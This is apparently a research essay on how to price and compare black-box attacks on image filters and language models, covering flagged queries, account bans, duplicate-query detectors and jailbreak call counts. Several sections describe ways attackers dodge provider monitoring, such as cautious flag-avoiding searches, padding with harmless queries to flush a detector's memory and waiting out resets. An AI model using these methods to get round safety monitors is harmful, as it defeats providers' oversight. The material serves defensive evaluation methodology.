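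Attacks that use scores usually start from the original picture, so if any wrong class will do, every query is flagged until the one that succeeds. Square Attack needed 134 queries per success in tests by Javeri and colleagues, so about 133 of them would have been flagged. The label-only RayS needed 244 flagged queries in the table, and a version redesigned by Debenedetti and colleagues needed 103. The classifiers and settings differed, so these numbers don't compare the attacks fairly, but they suggest that scores can lose much of their advantage over labels when the attacker's main concern is avoiding flags.

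Surrogate models can reduce flags as well as queries. In the hybrid attack by Suya and colleagues, the first picture sent probably worked in most cases, and those attacks would have caused no flags.

### 225 queries or 311

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS and their redesigned version on a commercial filter for indecent images, using 200 pictures. The filter rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag. To reach the same median change to the picture, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned attack needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged.

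The two attacks cost the same when

$$225\,c_0 + 172\,c_{\text{flagged}} = 311\,c_0 + 79\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

which gives $c_{\text{flagged}} = \tfrac{86}{93}\,c_0 \approx 0.92\,c_0$. The redesigned attack is therefore cheaper once a flag adds more than about 0.92 of the cost of a query. If flags add nothing, the original attack is cheaper by 86 queries. If a flag adds as much as 1,000 queries, the redesigned attack costs less than half as much as the original.

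The number of flags can also be converted into the number of accounts an attacker would need. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that a platform allows seven violations per account, so the original attack, with 172 flags, would need about 25 accounts, and the redesigned one, with 79, would need about 12. These accounts are hypothetical, since the service they tested is meant to receive indecent pictures and charges the same for every query.

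The limit of seven violations per account comes from Facebook's rules, but Facebook doesn't ban people at that point. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the seventh strike for most violations stops a user from posting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven days, and each one after that for 30 days. An attacker who waited out every restriction on a single account would need nearly six years for 79 flags and more than 13 years for 172. Meta also says it will disable accounts that keep breaking the rules, so no account is likely to last that long. If the limit were ten violations per account, the original attack, with 172 flags, would need 18 accounts, and the attack with 79 flags would need 8. The number of accounts depends heavily on the assumed limit, but the original attack needs roughly twice as many under either limit.

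Apart from its strike system, Meta has a "one and done" rule that disables an account for a single egregious violation. *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* describes this rule. It was published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and found the line between "severe" and "egregious" violations unclear. If every flag in the example fell under the rule, the two attacks would need 172 and 79 accounts.

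### Fewer flags, many more queries

The redesigned attack gets fewer queries flagged by searching for the boundary more cautiously. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor of a tall building from which an egg can fall without breaking. Each flagged query corresponds to a broken egg. Trying the floors one at a time from the bottom takes many drops but breaks only one egg.

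Suppose the boundary could be at any of 1,000 positions between an accepted picture and the forbidden one. Finding it gives the attacker about ten bits of information, whichever search they use. The table shows approximate averages for three searches, with the extra penalty for a flag measured in ordinary queries.

| Search | Queries | Flags | Bits per flag | Cheapest when a flag adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
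| Binary search | 10 | 5 | 2 | less than 7 queries |
| Steps of 32 positions, then single steps | 32 | 2 | 5 | 7 to 470 queries |
| Single steps from the accepted side | 500 | 1 | 10 | more than 470 queries |

The search with the fewest queries causes the most flags. Measuring bits per flagged query captures this difference but leaves out the cost of unflagged queries, which can become very large over a whole attack.

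In the extreme case of HopSkipJump, a redesigned version reduced flags by a factor of 1.56 but sent about 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. Applied to the table of ImageNet results, these factors mean about 340 fewer flags and 1.13 million more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that attacks of this type are probably worthwhile only if a flag costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query. For the redesigned HopSkipJump, dividing the added queries by the flags avoided gives a higher break-even cost ratio, about 3,300.

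That figure falls inside the range they consider realistic for platforms such as X, where they estimate that a flag costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. X allows 2,400 posts a day, and they guess that it suspends an account after five to ten violations, so one day's use of an account would allow 240 to 480 posts per violation, and several days' use would allow more. The redesigned HopSkipJump costs about 1.8 times as much as the original if a flag costs 1,000 times as much as a query, and about a quarter less than the original if it costs 10,000 times as much.

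Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, object that such attacks reduce flags while treating other queries as almost free. An earlier version of their paper, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), gives an example for the social network X. It assumes ten violations per account and a new account whenever the attacker reaches the daily posting limit. An attack with 100 flags and a million unflagged queries would then use up ten accounts through flags and about 400 through ordinary posts. The ImageNet results of Debenedetti and colleagues imply closer to 185,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, which would still use up about 77 accounts. An attacker willing to wait for the limit to reset would need fewer accounts but more time.

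Salmani and colleagues instead adjust the attack to the ratio between the two costs. Their search splits the remaining interval in proportion to the costs rather than in half, so the more a flag costs, the closer the next query stays to the accepted side. If both kinds of query cost the same, this is ordinary binary search, and if the cost of a flag is infinite, it becomes a search in single steps. At a ratio of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method. They also changed how the attack estimates a gradient, so fewer of its test pictures are flagged and each flagged one has more weight in the estimate.

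The 2026 version reports that, for the same total cost, the change to the picture was up to 40% smaller in some settings. The benefit depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an unflagged one. In the 2025 version, an attack called CGBA ended with a change 6% smaller when a flagged query cost five times as much, and 38% smaller when it cost 1,000 times as much. For the redesigned HopSkipJump, the change was less than half as large when a flagged query cost 100 times as much.

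### Why the risk does not simply add up

The cost formula assigns the same cost to every flag. That works for an attacker who can replace each banned account at a fixed price. If each flag independently has a 1% chance of causing a ban, 100 flags lead to one ban on average.

For an attacker with only one account, the important number is the probability of keeping it. After $k$ flags, each with ban probability $p$, that probability is

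$$(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the account survives 100 flags about 37% of the time, although adding up the risks would give a 100% chance of a ban. At the same $p$, an account would survive the original attack on the commercial filter, with 172 flags, about 18% of the time, and the redesigned attack, with 79 flags, about 45% of the time. Reducing the number of flags by a factor of 2.2 therefore makes the attacker 2.5 times as likely to keep the account.

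Even this calculation assumes that every flag carries the same risk. The table gives the probability that an account survives under this rule and two other simple ones.

| Rule | After 1 flag | After 6 flags | After 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flag brings a ban with probability 1% | 99% | 94% | 37% |
| The provider watches one account in 100 and bans it at the first flag | 99% | 99% | 99% |
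| The provider bans every account at the seventh flag | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No single figure for risk per flag describes all three rules. Testing accounts with one flag each would not distinguish the first two rules, even though their risks differ greatly after 100 flags. Under the third rule, an account survives six flags and is lost at the seventh.

### Detectors that compare queries

A provider can also look for attacks without relying on flags. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that compares each new picture with earlier ones. It reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 short codes, computed from different parts of the picture, and raises an alarm if more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint. Attackers have to send many near-identical pictures because they improve a picture through small changes. Ordinary users rarely send such pictures, so fewer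 than 0.1% of harmless pictures set off an alarm.

Li and colleagues tested a detector against five attacks on four image classifiers. It flagged four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. On ImageNet, it flagged HopSkipJump after about seven queries, while the attack typically needed 12,625 to succeed.

Blacklight looks for large numbers of almost identical pictures, whether or not the classifier flags them, so an unflagged query can give the attacker away just as easily as a flagged one. This undermines the strategy of avoiding flags by sending more unflagged queries. A search in single steps sends hundreds of almost identical pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their cost measure leaves out such defences.

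The consequences of detection depend on how the provider responds. Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with an older detector that raised an alarm after about 52 attack queries and then cleared its memory. If the attacker loses one account per alarm, an attack with 957 queries, the median for HopSkipJump on one small-image classifier, uses up about 18 accounts. Under this rule, the number of accounts lost rises with the total number of queries, flagged or not, so the attack with the fewest total queries is again the best for the attacker. Attackers who kept switching to new accounts still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the older detector.

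Blacklight instead compares queries from all accounts and refuses to answer those that match. A new account doesn't help the attacker, because the fingerprints of earlier queries remain in the database. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Refusing queries is also easier on honest users, who lose one reply after a false alarm but keep their accounts.

The attacker can still wait until the provider clears the database. In a simulation of this strategy, HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,125 queries spread over 1,092 resets, which would take about three years with one reset a day. A thousand queries is few for a label-only attack, so judging by the query count alone would make this look like an easy success.

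In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined another way to avoid detection. They ran Square Attack 100 times against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Without a detector, the attack always succeeded, after an average of 72 queries. With a version of Blacklight that stored only the last 50 queries, it succeeded before being detected in 13 runs. The attacker could avoid detection by sending enough unrelated, harmless pictures between rounds of the attack to push the earlier attack queries out of the detector's memory.

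The attack took about 15 rounds, so filling a memory of 50 queries between rounds would add roughly 700 queries, about ten times as many as the attack itself used. The attacker learns nothing about the classifier from the added queries, but they lower the risk of detection. They should count as target calls, and a study should report them separately so that readers can see how many queries the attack needs without a detector. This approach quickly becomes impractical against a larger memory, and Li and colleagues estimate that storing a million fingerprints takes only two gigabytes.

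Blacklight's results are from 2020, and Eykholt and colleagues mention that a more sophisticated attack on such detectors has appeared since then. They argue that a detector is useful even if it only slows attackers, because it gives the provider time to respond.

### What language-model providers publish

A query that succeeds against an image filter is unflagged, because success means getting past the filter. With a language model, the reply and the flag can come from different systems, so the model can refuse a request that no monitor marks as suspicious, or answer one that a monitor reports. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring for OpenAI models classifies both prompts and replies, and looks for patterns such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. A successful jailbreak could therefore be riskier for the attacker than the refused attempts before it.

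According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI doesn't publish how many flags lead to each step. Under this policy, the risk of losing access depends on how long the requests go on as well as how many there are.

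Individual users of an organisation's product can face stricter treatment. OpenAI may delay a reply while it runs more checks, or block a user completely after a single violation that it identifies with high confidence. It says it can't currently reverse such a block. The policy currently applies to risky activity in biology and chemistry. For models with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity above certain thresholds may lead to temporary limits on access during a review. One flagged query can lead to a short delay, the loss of a user's access or, together with others, the loss of a whole organisation's access.

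The attacker may not know which queries were flagged. A picture filter reveals its decision each time, but a monitor behind a language model may show no sign until the provider sends a warning. Outside researchers have the same difficulty, because they can count refusals and errors but would need the provider's records to determine $Q_{\text{flagged}}$.

Researchers sometimes test with accounts that the provider has agreed not to ban, which removes the risk of losing the account. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that one automated attack needed 660,000 queries (about $330) and another needed 800,000 (about $210), both on accounts exempt from bans.

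Published totals show that bans are common, but not how often a flag leads to one. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic bans accounts for several reasons, including repeated violations of its usage policy and registration from an unsupported location. To estimate the probability that a flag leads to a ban, we would need to know how many of these bans followed flagged queries and how many queries were flagged in total.

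## When must queries be converted before two models can be compared?

Whether two query counts need converting depends on what someone wants to compare. A company choosing between two image filters wants to know which deployed system is harder to attack. The interface is then part of the defence, along with rate limits, monitoring and bans, because an attacker has to deal with all of them. A researcher comparing two ways of training a classifier wants to know which model is more robust when the attacker gets the same kind of reply from both. Converting the counts can help the company, but it can't replace the test the researcher needs, which is to attack both models through the same interface.

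### One classifier behind two interfaces

The gradient-confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues makes a service much harder to attack using scores, but it doesn't change the classifier inside, so the classifier is no more robust.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) divides such additions into two types. Postprocessing happens after the model has made its prediction, and changes what the attacker observes but not the prediction itself. Preprocessing changes the input before it reaches the model, usually at random, so it can change the prediction. A label-only attacker therefore gets the same replies with or without postprocessing, but may get different ones with preprocessing. Researchers could reasonably treat a preprocessing step as part of the model, provided they say so.

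Whether an attacker sees the model's scores or only its labels matters when a study ranks defences. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) compared its defence, AAA, with adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. After Square Attack, which uses scores, with a limit of 2,500 queries, a classifier with AAA still labelled 80.59% of small pictures correctly, against 67.44% with adversarial training. But AAA leaves almost every label unchanged, so a label-only attacker faces practically the undefended classifier, whereas adversarial training moves the boundaries at which the labels change. A label-only test with enough queries could well reverse the ranking.

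Converting score queries into label queries would not show which classifier is stronger. The conversion rates for image classifiers ranged from about 1.7 to 234 label queries per score query. At those rates, an attack that takes 300 score queries would take between 510 and about 70,000 label queries, so a second classifier that is broken after 3,000 label queries could be stronger or weaker than the first. To narrow the range, the researcher needs the rate for the first classifier, and measuring it means attacking that classifier with labels alone, which is the test the conversion was supposed to avoid.

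Outsiders can often run this test themselves by discarding the scores from the richer interface, whereas adding scores to the poorer one requires the provider's help. If one service returns scores and another returns text with visible reasoning, neither reply includes everything in the other, so a fair test can use only the information both provide.

A result measured through one interface may not hold for another. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3 4B, the original and one with extra safety training. Within ten steps, PAIR, which needs only text from the target, succeeded on 98% of goals against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. GCG, which needs the weights, succeeded on 36% and 67% respectively. Which model was more robust therefore depended on the attack. With PAIR, it also depended on the attacker's computation, since the original was more robust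 when the attacker had little and the safety-trained version was more robust only when the attacker had more.

A shared interface also doesn't help if the studies measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one. They want each study to define success, the attacker's goals, and the resources and information the attacker gets.

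The judge must also have the same error rates on both models. In one of their examples, two models each comply half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of replies from each. But it misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. If the attacker stopped at the first reported success, the models would appear to need 2.2 and 1.7 queries on average, although they are equally easy to attack.

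### When one system costs more in every resource

Comparing deployed systems sometimes takes no conversion either. Suppose that, for the same success rate, an attack on system X uses amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of several resources, such as queries, flags and local computation, and an attack on system Y uses $y_1, \dots, y_n$. If $x_i \ge y_i$ for every resource, then

$$\sum_i p_i x_i \ \ge\ \sum_i p_i y_i$$

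for any prices $p_i$ that are zero or higher. X is never cheaper to attack than Y, and it is more expensive as soon as one of the resources it uses more of has a price above zero. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

He and colleagues use the same rule to compare attacks by their target calls and attacker calls. No attack that relies on an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate. ReNeLLM generally needed few target calls but many attacker calls, while PAIR and Rainbow Teaming needed more target calls but far fewer attacker calls. Choosing between these attacks therefore requires a price for each kind of call.

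In tests of ReCode, an attack built by He and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harder to attack than GPT-5, whatever an attacker call costs relative to a target call. ReCode makes one attacker call for every target call, up to 20 of each per goal. It succeeded on 85% of 100 goals against GPT-5, using an average of 7.19 calls of each kind, and on 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, using an average of 14.26.

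An attacker can choose a different method for each system, so dominance under one attack isn't enough to settle the comparison. A variant of ReCode did better against Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeding on 57% of goals with 9.75 attacker calls, but it still succeeded less often and used more calls than ReCode did against GPT-5. Best-of-N gave the opposite order, succeeding on 12% of goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5. However, a gap of five goals in 100 could easily be chance, and an attacker who could use ReCode would have little reason to choose Best-of-N for either model.

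### 18 queries per flag

Often, attacking one system takes more of one resource, while attacking the other takes more of a different one. Suppose two filters block forbidden pictures. System A returns scores, and system B returns only its decision. The best known attack on A needs an average of 300 queries per picture, of which the filter flags 250. The best known attack on B needs 3,000 queries, of which the filter flags 100. The attacks succeed equally often.

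Let a flag cost the attacker as much as $x$ ordinary queries, on top of the query itself. Attacking A then costs $300 + 250x$, and attacking B costs $3{,}000 + 100x$. The two are equal when

$$x = \frac{3{,}000 - 300}{250 - 100} = 18.$$

| A flag adds the cost of | Cost of attacking A, in queries | Cost of attacking B, in queries | Harder to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 queries | 300 | 3,000 | B |
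| 10 queries | 2,800 | 4,000 | B |
| 18 queries | 4,800 | 4,800 | Equal |
| 100 queries | 25,300 | 13,000 | A |
| 1,000 queries | 250,300 | 103,000 | A |

If both filters were paid services that charge the same for every query and ban nobody, B would be harder to attack. A would be harder to attack on a social network, where Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. They recommend that studies report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply the prices in their own setting.

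A study that reports only one of these numbers still assumes a relative cost for flagged and ordinary queries. The plain query count sets the extra cost of a flag to zero and makes B look ten times as hard to attack as A. Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest judging defences by the number of flagged queries an attack needs. This measure sets the cost of ordinary queries to zero and makes A look 2.5 times as hard to attack as B. A more informative comparison would state that A is harder to attack if a flag costs more than 18 queries, and B is harder if it costs less.

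The break-even point can be much less certain than the counts behind it, because it depends on the differences between them. If the attack on B caused 200 flags instead of 100, the break-even point would triple to 54 queries. With 250 flags or more, the attack on B would use at least as many queries and flags as the attack on A, so the ranking would no longer depend on how many queries a flag is counted as.

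Comparing prices also makes sense only if the attacker can buy more of whatever runs out. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries can attack only A, while one with unlimited queries but limited to 200 flags can attack only B. In these cases the limit determines which model can be attacked, so the study should state the limit instead of a price.

### Running the label-only attack on both

So far, the example compares deployed systems and doesn't show which classifier is more robust. To test that, someone has to ignore A's scores and run the same label-only attack on A as on B, where it took 3,000 queries and 100 flags.

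The result also matters for the deployed systems. A's interface returns everything a label-only attacker needs, so this attacker can choose between two attacks on A and will use the cheaper one. In general, if attack $a$ uses an amount $q_{a,i}$ of resource $i$, the cost of attacking a system is

$$C = \min_a \sum_i p_i\, q_{a,i}.$$

The table shows three invented results for the label-only attack on A.

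| Label-only attack on A | More robust classifier in this test | Harder to attack as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 queries, 60 flagged | B | B at any price |
| 9,000 queries, 300 flagged | A | B if a flag adds less than 18 queries, A if it adds more |
| 5,000 queries, 80 flagged | A if a flag adds less than 100 queries, B if it adds more | B below 18 queries, A from 18 to 100, B above 100 |

If the attack takes 2,000 queries and 60 flags, A is weaker on both measures. In that case, the earlier finding that A is harder to attack when flags are weighted heavily was wrong. It was reached only because nobody had tried an attack that avoids flags.

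If the attack takes 9,000 queries and 300 flags, A has the more robust classifier, but its scores let an attacker succeed with 300 queries. The provider could improve the system considerably by returning only labels. Converting the 300 score queries to label queries could not have shown this, because the published conversion rates are consistent with any number from 510 to 70,000.

With 5,000 queries and 80 flags, the ranking of the deployed systems changes twice as the number of queries counted per flag rises. The score attack on A has the lower total, in converted queries, until a flag counts as about 28 queries. Beyond that, the label-only attack has the lower total, which rises more slowly than the total for attacking B and falls below it at 100 queries per flag. A study that checked only two conversion rates, such as 10 and 1,000, would find B harder to attack both times and miss the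 range in between where A is harder.

Each of these results is for a single label-only attack. A different attack might work better against A than against B, so a careful evaluator runs several on both systems and keeps the best attack for each.

### A success rate with a price inside

Some metrics combine success and cost in one number, which can hide the price. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose one for jailbreaks. A failed attack scores zero. A successful attack on goal $i$ that uses $K_i$ steps after the first scores

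$$1 - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the maximum number of extra steps and $c$ sets the size of the discount. They choose $c = 0.2$, so a success at the last step still scores 0.8. The average over all goals is the cost-aware success rate, and a higher value means that the model is easier to attack.

Menon and Cheng report this figure next to the ordinary success rate, so readers can recalculate it for any other $c$ up to 1. The table shows the recalculated figures for GCG, which they ran for 250 steps on 100 goals against three open models with 7 billion parameters.

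| Discount $c$ | Vicuna | Zephyr | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary success rate) | 54.0% | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| 0.2 (used by Menon and Cheng) | 45.3% | 45.1% | 39.0% |
| 0.5 | 32.3% | 33.2% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 13.4% | 11.0% |

Vicuna goes from the easiest model to attack to the hardest as the discount changes, trading places with Zephyr at about 0.27 and with Mistral at about 0.96. The swap with Zephyr means little because the two models' ordinary success rates differ by a single goal. But the study gives no reason for choosing a discount of 0.2 over 0.3 or 0.9, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

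The ranking of attacks is just as sensitive to the discount. On Mistral, PAIR had an ordinary success rate of 31%, and PAP, which sends a single rewritten prompt, had 25%. The discount lowers PAIR to 24.8% and leaves PAP at 25%, so PAP ranks higher. With any discount below about 0.19, PAIR would still have ranked higher.

The maximum $N$ also affects the result. Each attack appears to have its own, so a success that takes PAIR's full 20 steps is penalized as much as one that takes GCG's full 250. If both attacks used GCG's maximum, PAIR's score on Mistral would fall only from 31% to about 30.96%, and PAIR would clearly beat PAP.

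Menon and Cheng justify the discount by arguing that every extra call gives the provider another chance to detect the attack. If each call carried the same independent risk, a 20% chance of detection over the whole attack would mean a risk of about 1.2% per call for PAIR and 0.09% for GCG. The study contains no evidence that a monitor would be 13 times as likely to notice a PAIR prompt as a GCG prompt. With a constant risk per call, the total risk would also rise fastest at the beginning, whereas the squared discount rises fastest at the end.

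This reasoning fits GCG poorly, because an attacker who runs it has the model's weights and can do all 250 steps on a private machine, where no provider is watching. GCG ran for all 250 steps every time, but the metric counts only the steps up to the one that produced the best string, as measured by GCG's own objective. PAIR also ran for all 20 steps, and its scores fall by exactly a fifth on all three models, as they would if the metric counted all 20 steps for every success. Reporting the number of target calls at which each attack first succeeded would avoid these problems and let readers apply their own discount.

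### How cryptographers keep resources apart

Cryptographers faced a similar choice in the 1990s and chose several separate limits over a single total. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000), the full version of a 1997 conference paper, describes an attacker by limits including running time, the number of messages the attacker can have encrypted, and the total length of the resulting ciphertext. For attackers who can also have ciphertexts decrypted, it adds limits on the number of those queries and the amount of text they return.

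Earlier work often measured only an attack's running time, since an attacker can't make more queries than there is time for. Bellare et al. object that queries and running time differ in practice, because it is usually harder to get a legitimate user's device to encrypt something than to do more computation on the attacker's own computer. He et al. object to a single total in FLOPs for much the same reason.

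Their results also show why the number of queries doesn't measure the amount of text. They analyse three ways of using a block cipher, which encrypts short blocks of $l$ bits, to encrypt longer messages. Suppose the attacker sees $n$ blocks in total from $q$ queries. Apart from any weakness in the cipher itself, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most as follows.

| Method | Limit on the attacker's advantage | What it depends on |
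|---|---|---|
| Cipher block chaining | $(n^2-n)/2^l$ | Total length only |
| Counter mode with random starting points | $n(q-1)/2^l$ | Total length and number of queries |
| Counter mode with a running counter | 0 | Neither |

An attacker might see $2^{32}$ blocks of 64 bits each, or about 34 gigabytes. For cipher block chaining, the limit is then about 1, which guarantees nothing, whether the blocks came from one query or a billion. With random starting points, the limit is zero for a single query and about one in four million for 1,000 queries. How much a query helps an attacker therefore depends on the system under attack, even in a field with exact formulas.

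The US standards agency NIST set a limit on queries when it asked for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* lets evaluators assume that an attacker can have at most $2^{64}$ chosen ciphertexts decrypted, though they may also consider attacks that need more. A device that answered a million queries per second would take over 580,000 years to reach that number. The limit is part of the threat model and is separate from any limit on the attacker's computation.

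For computation, NIST compares each method with a familiar task, such as finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility. An attack on the method must need at least about as many resources as that task by every measure that NIST considers potentially relevant, which is a dominance rule. One of these measures accounts for how many operations must run one after another, much as a count of rounds does for attacks on AI models. NIST chose broad categories over exact scores because it expected large uncertainties about future attacks and computers.

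The numbers in cryptography mean something different from those for attacks on AI models. Bellare and colleagues give a limit that holds for every attacker with the stated resources, including attackers using methods nobody has invented. The limit depends on the block cipher being sound, and NIST acknowledges that security proofs generally rest on unproven assumptions. But researchers can examine one such assumption for decades and rely on it in many systems.

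Attack costs for AI models usually come from measurements of known attacks. If the best known attack on model A takes 300 queries, someone might later find one that takes 30. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite tests in which attacks designed around 12 recent defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the original studies had reported almost no successful attacks. Even dominance is therefore provisional when it rests on measurements, and researchers should report which attacks they tried and how hard they tried to improve them.

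### A template for reporting a comparison

The table below compares the two invented filters, assuming that the label-only attack on A took 9,000 queries. It also includes invented details that a real study would need.

| What to report | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the attacker | Full scores | Label only |
| Attacker's goal | Get a forbidden picture accepted, within a fixed limit on the change | The same |
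| Success rate | 90% of 500 pictures | 90% of the same 500 pictures |
| Attacks tried, each tuned for the system | Four with scores, three with labels | Three with labels |
| Best attack on the deployed system | 300 target calls, 250 flagged, 50 rounds | 3,000 target calls, 100 flagged, 950 rounds |
| Label-only attack | 9,000 target calls, 300 flagged, 2,850 rounds | 3,000 target calls, 100 flagged, 950 rounds |
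| Local computation | Negligible | Negligible |
| Harder to attack as deployed | If a flag adds more than 18 queries | If a flag adds less than 18 queries |
| More robust to the label-only attack | Yes, in every resource | No |
| Resources without a price | Rounds | Rounds |

Listing the resources without converting them to queries lets readers choose their own conversion rates. If waiting for each round is as burdensome to the attacker as making one query, the total for attacking B rises by 950 queries and the total for attacking A by 50. The break-even then rises from 18 queries per flag to 24.
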